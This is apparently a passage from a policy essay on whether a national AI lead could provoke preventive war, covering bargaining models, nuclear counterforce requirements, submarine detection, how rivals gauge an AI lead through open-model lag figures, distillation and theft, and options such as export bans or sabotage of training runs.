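This route is also the easiest to overestimate. A handful of officials would decide whether to attack, and they would rely more on intelligence reports than on social media. A rival that controls its own media could block much of the campaign. It would be hard to know whether any change in opinion came from the messages or from events. A rival that caught the leader faking reassurance would also be less likely to believe a sincere offer, which the commitment problem already makes hard to believe.

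### How software affects the danger

Better software could protect the leader while it builds. The leader could use it to repair its own networks, which would give the rival fewer ways to sabotage its data centres from a distance. It could also upgrade its existing air defences and watch for preparations for an attack. Scharre mentions the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when American intelligence saw troops massing and shared what it knew with European allies. He thinks AI could make surprise attacks harder to achieve.

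If the leader in the invented timeline repairs its networks by month 5, before the rival is convinced of the lead, the rival has no chance to strike before the repair. If the repairs run from month 6 to month 12, the rival can see its ways into those networks disappearing and has a reason to use them while it can. Software can't protect a building from a missile, so even a leader that finished early would remain exposed to physical attack.

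Software could also convince the rival that it has no time to wait. If the rival believes the leader could blind its forces at any time from month 0, it can't safely put off deciding whether to attack until the new weapons are about to arrive. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country is less likely to attack when it believes it has time to respond to an AI breakthrough. They place "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity, between AI that improves gently and AI that improves abruptly.

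*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides a little evidence on how people might react. It reports on exercises about how the US government should respond to the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Participants who thought it would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. They may have been bolder than a cabinet would be, because participants in a tabletop exercise don't face the consequences of a real war. The link between fearing a first-mover advantage and wanting to act fast is still plausible.

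Fear of a software attack can also turn a preventive motive into a preemptive one. If the rival thinks the leader is about to disable its missiles, it may fire them first. States face a similar pressure in cyber operations to use their access to enemy networks before the enemy closes it. AI might ease that pressure if it let them quickly regain lost access.

The risk of preventive attack also depends on whether a software advantage lasts. In the bargaining model, with even odds and a war that costs each side 1, the rival attacks first if its chance of winning is about to fall permanently from 0.5 to 0.3. It waits if the fall comes from a flaw that it will repair after one period. Once the fall has happened, the rival can let the leader take the whole stake for that period and still expect a future worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. At the start, waiting is therefore worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24, which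 is more than the 4 it would get by attacking.

A larger temporary advantage is more dangerous, because the leader may prefer to attack before it lapses. If the rival's chance of winning falls to 0.2 for one period, the leader's rises to 0.8, and a war in that period is worth 8 − 1 = 7 to the leader. Peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, since the rival can insist on its usual 4 of the 10 once it has repaired the flaw. The leader now has a preventive motive too, because its strength is about to decline, so it attacks. A rival that foresees this attacks before the advantage arrives. The example assumes a war far less destructive than a nuclear one, but the leader would be tempted to use the flaw before it is repaired even if the numbers were different.

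A model that can find flaws in the leader's networks can also find them in the rival's, so the leader might frighten the rival even if all of its cyber work were defensive. Mitre warned that beliefs about a first-mover advantage could become as important as the technology itself. Because the rival can't easily observe the leader's software, it might base its beliefs partly on published test results and on labels such as "Critical", even though neither shows how the model would perform against a defended military network.

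## When would the lead be secure against a nuclear-armed rival?

In the invented timeline, the lead is secure by month 48. A large enough stock of missiles, drones and air defences might make it secure against a rival without nuclear weapons. But a nuclear-armed rival could still destroy the factories that made them, and the surrounding cities, in about half an hour. The leader's own missiles would make such an attack suicidal, but a rival that expected to be destroyed anyway might launch it. The leader also could not safely use its new strength to take anything the rival would risk a nuclear war to keep. Against such a rival, the gap ends only when the leader can prevent or survive nuclear retaliation.

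Economic growth, however fast, doesn't make a lead secure against a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon, who developed the bargaining account of war, explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side tends to win. He says conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker side can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of the United States and China, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

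In a November 2025 interview with Rodriguez for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways the leader could escape retaliation. It could destroy the rival's entire arsenal in what strategists call a *splendid first strike*, stop the launch order from reaching the weapons, or intercept whatever the rival launched.

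A leader would probably combine a first strike with missile defence. Suppose the rival has 600 warheads, about the number *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, gives for China. If the strike destroys 95 percent of them, 30 are left, and a defence that stops 90 percent of those lets three through. If the strike and the defence each have a 99 percent chance of stopping any given warhead, and the outcomes are all independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 6 percent.

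How much nuclear retaliation a government would risk is a political question. Winter-Levy says that most academics see little value in destroying even 90 percent of a large arsenal, because the rest would still devastate the attacker. US policy has long favoured *damage limitation*, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that takes this view might consider itself secure sooner, and might also frighten its rival sooner.

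### Six requirements and a price

Some writers think an AI lead would overcome all of this quickly. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who claims that the military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". A more detailed argument comes from Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He lists six things that an attacker would have to do at the same time:

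1. Keep the rival from *launching on warning*, that is, firing before the incoming warheads land.
2. Find and destroy its nuclear-armed submarines.
3. Find and destroy its mobile launchers, the trucks that carry missiles.
4. Destroy all its hardened silos, each of which takes almost a direct hit.
5. Intercept the missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, since even a perfect strike would be expected to kill tens of millions through fallout.

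Pimpale thinks none of these is physically impossible, and that deterrence has lasted because doing them all at the necessary scale costs too much. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, even without better robots. The leader could then afford radar satellites to search for submarine wakes and trucks on roads, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which he thinks might reduce the death toll to tens of thousands.

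The central idea is the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the price of a weapon with what the other side must spend to neutralise it. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. Every dollar the rival spends on missiles forces the leader to spend ten, so the rival can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the rival has to spend ten dollars for every dollar the leader spends.

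But a tenfold saving turns a $10 million interceptor into a $1 million one, which only makes the two sides equal. Reaching $100,000 takes a hundredfold saving. Interceptors also miss. Pimpale gives current American ones an accuracy of 55 percent, so the leader would need six per missile for a 99 percent chance of a hit, assuming that the misses are independent. If the rival spends $100 million on 100 more missiles, the leader has to spend:

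| Price of an interceptor | One per missile | Six per missile |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| $1 million | $100 million | $600 million |
| $100,000 | $10 million | $60 million |

If the saving is tenfold and accuracy stays at today's level, the leader still pays six times as much as the rival. Decoys that copy the radar and heat signatures of real warheads make this worse because, as Winter-Levy points out, building more of them is often much cheaper than building more interceptors.

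Another disadvantage of interceptors in orbit is that most are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 in orbit to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million. In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale proposes a constellation of about 100,000. By the post's estimate, this could handle roughly 60 such missiles launched together from one area. That might be enough after a very successful first strike, but far too few if the strike went badly.

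### Would costs fall that far?

Pimpale supports his forecast with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 percent. Most of this spending pays for mental work that AI might do. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to making and launching the product.

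Even if AI did all the research and office work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three, because the cost of making and launching the hardware would remain. To cut total costs tenfold, that cost would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that much of it could, because research and office work also make components expensive. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Testing and design account for much of the difference, and manufacturers spread those costs over very few units.

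The argument works better for satellites than for a finished weapon that has to pass flight tests. Qualification testing is partly paperwork and partly shaking, freezing and firing the actual hardware, and AI makes only the paperwork cheap. Orders for 100,000 units would lower prices even without AI, because the design costs would be spread over many more units. A tenfold saving seems possible for some components, but Pimpale's evidence doesn't show that a whole missile shield would see the same saving.

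He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. In his longer study he puts the current American lead over China at seven months. If China got the same savings seven months later, its $1 million missile would cost $100,000 and the old ratio would return. The leader's cost advantage therefore lasts only as long as its AI lead. Pimpale thinks the software feedback loop could widen that lead, and his argument depends heavily on this.

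### Finding every submarine

Radar and light hardly penetrate seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Increased shipping is also making the oceans noisier, and submarines are getting quieter. Winter-Levy told *80,000 Hours* that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide underwater.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale reports that radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and that in clear weather lasers can detect even a stationary one down to about 200 metres. He accepts that either method would reveal a submarine only temporarily, so the leader would need underwater drones to keep track of it.

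If each drone can detect a submarine within five miles, the leader would need about 250,000 drones to watch 20 million square miles of ocean, not counting replacements for those that leave to recharge. At one false alarm per drone per year, the leader would get almost 700 a day, and on the day of the strike it must know which alarms are real. AI could greatly reduce the false alarms, but the physics of sound would still limit how far away a drone could detect a submarine.

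The leader would do better to follow each submarine from its port. American forces did something like this from the 1960s to the 1980s, when Soviet submarines were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters near Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But today Russia and China generally keep their submarines near home, where they can hunt the leader's drones. They can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers to mislead the drones. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that a worried country could even put missile submarines in a large lake, such as Lake Baikal.

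Missing a single submarine could be catastrophic. According to Winter-Levy, one might carry as many as 200 warheads. If it fired them all, a defence that stopped 99 percent would still let two through on average. Treating each warhead's odds as independent, as in the example of 600, makes the leader's task look easier than it is, because the warheads on a submarine survive or are destroyed together.

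Mobile launchers are easier to find, since a satellite can see a truck and the leader can train its AI on pictures from military parades. But the countermeasures are cheap too. Lalwani mentions nets over roads, dummy trucks, and moving at night or under cloud. If a rival with 100 launchers adds 900 convincing dummies, the leader must attack all 1,000 vehicles or be very sure which ones are real.

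### Stopping the order to launch

An attacker that can't find the weapons might try to cut them off from their commanders. The last section's doubts about cyberattack apply more strongly here, because nuclear command networks are probably among the best defended anywhere. The American network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Parts of these networks run on different software, and some may not be digital.

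A delay could still help the attacker. Pimpale doubts that AI could hack an early-warning system outright, but thinks it could confuse operators or make them distrust their screens. Missiles fired from submarines near the rival's coast could reach targets 2,000 kilometres away in ten minutes, and he estimates that leaders would need more than fifteen to assess the attack and order a response. By then many of the silos would be destroyed, but the rival's submarines at sea would survive, and their crews might not need an order to retaliate. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system was designed to retaliate automatically if the country's leaders were killed.

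Fearon adds that the effects of a cyberattack wear off, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival restored its communications. He is confident that a careful state could protect its essential communication links, for example by using printed tables of random codes that are not stored on any network.

Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that is supposed to travel thousands of miles. Fearon asks why a state couldn't smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's country, given how much cocaine and other contraband gets past the police. The leader's AI might get very good at catching smugglers, but to be secure, the leader would need it to catch all of them and would need to know that it had done so.

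### A strike that nobody can rehearse

The leader has to decide on the strike before it knows whether the strike will work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple formula for this choice. If π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the strike itself, then striking is worthwhile only if the gain from success is more than

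(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If retaliation costs 1,000 and the strike costs 1, then at a π of 0.9 a first strike is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 112. The threshold falls to 11 at 0.99 and to 2 at 0.999. Better AI could therefore make a first strike far more tempting if it raised the leader's estimate of π from 0.9 to 0.999.

No one can test such an estimate. The leader can't practise sinking all of the rival's submarines at once, and even testing its malware on the rival's real command network might look like the start of the war. Fearon doesn't see how AI could reliably estimate the odds for thousands of uncertain steps that have never been carried out together. Suppose the AI's estimate is 99.9 percent, but its makers allow a one-in-ten chance that the rival's decoys have fooled the whole system. If a fooled system means a failed strike, π is about 0.9 despite the AI's estimate, and the gain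 must again exceed 112.

A desperate or reckless government might attack anyway, but most leaders would presumably want more than a computer's assessment before they fired hundreds of nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses its formula to contrast the Cold War with a race to artificial general intelligence. It assumes that the winner of this race will dominate every other state in every domain. This assumption leaves out the gap between a software lead and fielded military power, since the winner would still have to find its rival's submarines.

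Patell and Guest take their definition of decisive strategic advantage from a manuscript by Coates, which they listed as forthcoming in February 2026. They report that the manuscript concludes technical conditions make such an advantage unlikely, even for the only state with powerful AI. That agrees with Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani, but it adds little support until others can examine the reasoning.

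### Can the rival adapt in time?

The sceptics' case depends on the rival responding. Winter-Levy says the critical comparison is between how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast other states adapt. He concedes that a very fast advance could create periods of danger, and that the Soviet Union was slow to quieten its submarines. Fearon similarly concedes that the speed of countermeasures would depend on political and organisational circumstances. Neither shows that a government would notice the danger and act within, say, two years.

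There is reason to doubt that the lead would be secure. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which considers the threat to the American deterrent, warns that strategic systems generally take a very long time to modify, so it might be impossible to keep ahead of an adversary whose research AI had greatly accelerated. Even so, according to the paper, constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to inflict unacceptable damage.

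How long the leader can track the rival's submarines depends largely on which countermeasure the rival needs. Suppose the rival sees the leader start building a network of ocean sensors that will take 24 months to finish. If the rival can defeat the network with decoys that take six months to build, the leader will never be able to track the submarines. If the rival instead needs a new class of submarine that takes ten years to build, the leader will be able to track the existing ones for eight years. The leader must also be able to find every missile truck during the same period, because finding only the submarines is of no use to it.

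Pimpale expects the leader to win this race because its stronger AI lets it answer countermeasures faster than the rival can devise them. He writes that the easiest strike would come "out of the blue" in peacetime, when mobile launchers are parked in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. But a rival that noticed the 100,000 interceptors in his scenario going into orbit could send out its launchers and more of its submarines within weeks, without any new technology. The leader could try to disguise some of the preparations, and better analysis of images it already collects might go unnoticed, but the largest projects would be hard to hide.

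The rival also has the easier task, because it has to keep only one means of retaliation working, while the leader has to defeat them all. Pimpale is right about a rival such as China only if costs fall a long way, the leader turns the savings into working hardware, and both happen before the rival gets similar AI or spreads out its forces. The sceptics are right if any of these conditions fails, though a sufficiently fast advance could meet all three.

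### A gap that may not close

In his longer study, Pimpale estimates that a state could escape nuclear deterrence two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead. Month 48 in the invented timeline falls within that range. But he sets his scenario in the mid-2030s and counts the years from when AI can automate most engineering work. A state that pulled ahead earlier, with AI that was mainly good at programming, would have to wait longer.

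*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a middle position, arguing that nuclear weapons give a rival time, and that the value of that time depends on the rival. China has its own AI industry, so it could use the time to build new forces, which would give it more time. Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI. Unless China helped it, its arsenal would slowly become obsolete, though this might take decades. Smaller nuclear powers would be in danger sooner because they have fewer warheads to destroy.

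The gap probably lasts well over a decade against China or a similar rival, and it may never close. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. An extremely fast industrial explosion could prove this forecast wrong, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is. The leader might have the best conventional forces in the world in month 48 and still be unable to force a nuclear-armed rival to give up anything vital.

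If the gap never closes and the rival knows it won't, the rival has no deadline for an attack. But if the rival wrongly believes that its deterrent has five years left, it still has the motive to attack that the bargaining model describes. The steps that preserve a deterrent also carry risks. Launchers that drive faster crash more often, and a government that fears losing its communications may let junior officers decide when to fire. Rendall and colleagues think that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Dead Hand as a precedent.

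## Can the rival see the lead, and can it catch up in time?

In the invented timeline, the rival becomes convinced in month 6 that the leader is ahead. A real government might take much longer, depending on how the leader used its AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy pointed out that if the United States used AI to get more out of intelligence it already collects, other states might not know that anything had changed. If it instead filled the ocean with sensors or built a vast missile defence, other states could see the work under way and would have more time to prepare countermeasures.

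A rival would get good warning if the leader built new weapons, but perhaps none if the leader gained its advantage through software alone. For example, the rival might see a new missile factory a year before the missiles arrived, but it might never learn that the leader had begun to read the rival's coded messages.

### What a rival can observe

A rival can most easily observe a model that is on public sale. Its engineers can subscribe to the model and test it. They can also read the technical reports in which, as Dotterrer notes for the Modern War Institute, leading labs describe their training methods. According to Elbaum, Anthropic has accused Chinese labs, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to send its Claude models millions of queries. The alleged purpose was to copy Claude, but that many queries would also have shown the labs in detail what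 the models can do.

Such tests cover only what a company has released. Elbaum describes a recent executive order that creates a voluntary system for giving the US government some advanced models up to 30 days before their public release. He wants the Pentagon to go further and pay companies to hold back a breakthrough model while the military puts it to use. By the time the rival could test the model, American forces would have had it for months.

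Data centres are hard to hide. Dotterrer counts more than 4,000 in the United States and roughly 400 in China. Elbaum estimates that the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing and China 15 percent. Chip purchases also leave records of orders and shipments. But satellite images don't show whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions, train a new model or run thousands of AI researchers.

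A rival can't directly observe unreleased models, what the military does with them, or how much they speed up research. The effect on research may matter most, because it determines how fast the lead grows, and even the developers may not know how large it is. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. A spy in a lab could learn a lot, but if one ambitious informant reports that the lab's AI is improving itself, the rival government can't easily check.

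Rendall and colleagues also warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had secretly broken into its computers. Both sides could then expect to win.

### Two ways to be wrong

The rival can miss a real lead or react to one that doesn't exist, and anything it does to avoid one error tends to make the other more likely.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the leader has a secret lead that will shift the balance of power next year. It then notices that the leader's top labs have stopped releasing new models. The chance that the labs would stop is 80 percent if the lead is real and 20 percent if it isn't, because a company might also hold back a model for safety reasons. The rival's estimate of the chance that the lead is real should rise to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 percent.

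In the earlier bargaining example with an unknown date, the rival attacked once it put the chance of a shift above 22 percent. Its estimate here is above that threshold, so it would attack now, and in more than two out of three such cases there would be no lead.

The rival could wait for a second sign, equally reliable and independent of the first. If there were no lead, its chance of a false alarm would fall from 20 percent to 4 percent. But its chance of missing a real lead would rise from 20 percent to 36 percent.

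When war would be nuclear, acting on a false alarm would be so disastrous that a sensible government would demand much stronger evidence before attacking. Winter-Levy adds that states know what nuclear war looks like, but nobody knows how bad it would be if another state won the AI race. This is a reason to expect leaders to wait, though a government that had convinced itself that losing the race meant destruction might not.

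Alarm can also come from people who gain by spreading it. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they know more about AI than any government does and have an interest in policies that favour competition. Rendall and colleagues worry that China could feel compelled to race if the story took hold.

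### What leaders seem to believe in 2026

At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains that Trump and his officials now use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, rather than in its literal sense of AI that surpasses the brightest humans. Trump also called it the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution. He evidently thinks that AI is very important and that his country is ahead, but the speech does not show that he expects a decisive military advantage.

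China's foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to Trump's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Chinese officials could still misunderstand if an American president one day announced superintelligence in the strict sense, because they would have heard the word used for ordinary AI for years.

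In January, Xi Jinping also called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation", though he put it in the same class as quantum computing and biotechnology (Tom's Hardware, *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech*, 2026). By July he was warning scientists of an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", a change of tone that Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) considers significant. Later that month, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he made his first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI. Rebecca Arcesati notes this in DigiChina's *Forum*, but she doubts it shows that Chinese leaders share the worries of Western safety researchers, because Chinese policy also uses "control" to mean political control or cybersecurity.

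Specialists disagree about how much artificial general intelligence (AGI) matters to Beijing. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls it a top-priority project. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) reports that the five-year plan of March 2026 was the first major national policy document to mention AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues instead that Chinese strategy favours long-term development and that the idea of a race is misleading.

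These views may be compatible. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) visited the Shanghai conference and reported in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese labs define artificial general intelligence as "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. A government could give such a technology high priority without thinking that whoever builds it first will rule the world. If Beijing thinks this way, it is closer to the replacement doctrine than to the dominance doctrine, and more likely to miss a real lead than to imagine one.

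The evidence for this is thin, because leaders choose their public words for an audience, and a government that feared an American breakthrough would have good reason to hide it. Beliefs can also change quickly. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina discussion, observes that Beijing treated the safety of advanced models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and gave it more attention once they approached the frontier.

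Outsiders can't even be sure what the two leaders tell each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese state news agency's account, which Rediff quotes, Xi called for AI in general to remain "under human control".

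### How far followers trail

A rival has less reason to attack if it expects to catch up before the leader fields anything new. Several organisations measure how far *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models, which users can access only through the developer. The leading open models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones American, so this gap is a rough guide to how far China trails the United States.

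Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models only on cyber skills. The newest figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which also includes a test of reasoning about flat-pack furniture from photographs.

| Source | What it measures | Lag of open models |
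|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag has since shrunk on its tests. Epoch's later cyber figure is at the top of AISI's new range, but the two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag is growing again.

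A short lag can hide a large difference in ability. The programmer yaroslavvb (2026) gives an example from June in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is the time it took to match the older model, and no one could know how long an open model would take to reach 60 until one did.

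Followers may also do worse on the hardest tasks. The British and American government testing institutes tested how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 could get towards exploiting 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent and that Kimi K3 scored far lower, though it did better than any earlier open model. An army that needed a working attack on a well-defended network would care more about this result than about an average lag of four months.

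A country's open models are not always its best. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its most capable models. Such limits would make China's open models appear to fall further behind even if its labs did not. American labs also have unreleased models, and leaving those out makes China's lag look shorter than it is.

### Months against years

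Even a seven-month lag is short compared with a build-out that takes years. In the invented timeline, a rival seven months behind matches the leader's month-0 AI in month 7, 17 months before the leader's first new weapon enters service. If the rival then builds as fast as the leader did, its own new weapons enter service in month 31. Only the leader has such weapons for the seven months in between, and it has few of them during that time. The rival can usually wait out such a brief disadvantage, and the lasting shift in power it feared does not happen.

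But a rival with an equally good model still has less AI labour if it has less computing power to run copies of it. On Elbaum's figures, the United States has five times as much high-end computing as China, so it could run roughly five times as many copies of the same model. Engineers told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the best. Huawei compensates by linking up to 8,192 of them into one system, which works better for training a model than for running it cheaply. Chinese labs still train their best models largely on Nvidia's advanced chips, which they get access to through partners abroad, and the United States could try to cut off that supply in a crisis.

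Suppose the leader needs 5 months to design the new weapons and 19 months for everything else. If the rival's models are 7 months behind and it works at the same speed, its weapons arrive in month 31. If it has a fifth as many AI engineers and its design work takes five times as long, they arrive in month 51. This second case is close to the worst, because each extra engineer usually helps less and the rival could move computing from civilian work to weapons. Still, a 7-month lag in models could become a much longer lag in weapons.

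### Could a small lead grow?

People who expect an intelligence explosion have a different objection, which is that past lags are a poor guide once AI does most of the research. Imagine that the leader is six months ahead when its AI begins to speed up research in month 0. For three months research runs at twice the old pace, and the pace then doubles every three months. The rival follows exactly the same path six months later. The table measures progress from the point where the speed-up begins, in months of work at the old pace:

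| Month | Leader | Rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 12 | 90 | 18 | 72 |

After a year, the rival is still only six months behind on the calendar, but the leader is ahead by six years of progress at the earlier pace. The difference in ability can therefore grow rapidly even if the lag stays at four or seven months. If the rival had less computing power, its research would speed up more slowly, so the lag would grow too.

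Even this leader would have to build things. But AI that far ahead might find a software-only route that no one has thought of, or shorten the build-out considerably. It is unclear whether six months would be enough to exploit either, and the rival would have to judge that without seeing the software.

But the rival may not have to repeat the leader's research. Dotterrer contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for decades, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because enriched uranium is scarce and governments can deny it to others. AI, by contrast, runs on commercial chips, and its main ideas appear in public papers. In January 2025 DeepSeek used techniques from Western research to produce a model that rivalled the best American ones, despite having much less computing power. Other Chinese labs built on its work within months.

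*Distillation* is a more direct way to copy. A developer sends many questions to a strong model (the teacher) and trains a weaker one (the student) on the answers. The student can learn much of what the teacher does without the enormous cost of discovering it, and the developer needs only access to the answers. Elbaum thinks distillation is highly likely to account for a significant part of China's progress, because it makes up for the shortage of computing, but he says the exact share would be hard to work out.

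A leader could make distillation much harder by keeping its best model private, and it would have strong reason to do so during an intelligence explosion. It would probably also stop publishing its methods. Distillation may have limits even when the teacher model is public, and The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on the hardest exploits. The methods that have kept followers close would then be least effective during an intelligence explosion, when the rival would be most alarmed.

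A trained model is a set of files that a rival could steal before any public release. If the rival stole the leader's model in month 6, it would gain 18 months' worth of progress at once. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. But the rival would still need chips to run the stolen model, and with a fifth of the leader's computing power, it would soon start to fall behind again. To keep up, it might have to steal a new version every few months, while the leader's AI got better at catching spies.

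At the current pace, and as long as companies sell the public models nearly as good as their best, a rival such as China would probably have comparable software long before the leader finished a build-out. The reply about research feedback is persuasive only if AI greatly speeds up research and the leader can keep the results secret. No one has shown that both will happen. A rival that relies on copying might still be alarmed when the leader cuts off access, because it would lose its best source of information about the lead and an important way to close it.

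Some of this can be tested over the next year. If American companies block distillation and Chinese models fall further behind, then copying accounted for much of their earlier progress. If companies block it and the lag stays the same, Chinese labs are better at independent research than Elbaum supposes. Results on new and difficult tests would be the most informative, especially if testers reported the difference in scores as well as the lag in months.

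Competition among American labs could provide evidence on whether using AI for research compounds a small lead. If it does, the lab that relies on AI most heavily for research should pull away from American competitors with similar amounts of computing. If those competitors keep catching up within a few months, a foreign rival with good engineers and enough chips probably could too. To judge this, outsiders would need to know when each lab finished its models as well as when it released them, and at present only the labs can provide the completion dates.

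## What could a rival attack, and would it work?

A rival that expects to match the leader's software within a few months can wait, but one that has too few chips, or has lost access to the leader's models, may try to slow the leader down. Its options range from withholding exports to threatening nuclear war. Most would only delay the leader, so their value depends on what the rival could do with the extra time.

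### From export bans to nuclear threats

*Export denial and theft* are the mildest options, and governments already use both. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. China refines most of the world's rare earths, so it could withhold the magnets that American robots and missiles need. The shortage would set in slowly as stocks ran out, but it might last for years because new mines take a long time to open. It wouldn't affect AI models that were already running. Theft doesn't slow the leader, but it may serve the rival just as well by helping it keep up.

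*Covert sabotage* could mean corrupting a training run or damaging the machines with malware. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, but leaves open whether a state could do it repeatedly. If a run needs 90 days and an attack forces the developers to discard 20 days of work, one attack stretches the run to 110 days. If an attack comes every 30 days, the developers have completed only 60 days of work after the sixth attack, on day 180, and they finish the run on day 210.

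Keeping up that pace would be hard. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version. They might notice the damage within hours, and each attack would reveal a weakness they could repair. He also notes that Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. If a similar attack destroyed 11 percent of the leader's AI chips, a one-year project would take about 13.5 months.

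AI could make sabotage more effective. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on what cyberattacks achieve, and that AI will ease that shortage. But the leader, which would be defending against the sabotage, has the better AI.

*Blockade or seizure of supply* would keep chips, machines or fuel from reaching the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A blockade is traditionally an act of war, though it leaves the other side to decide whether to fire first. The leader's data centres would keep running on the chips they had, so a blockade would limit their growth more than their current operations.

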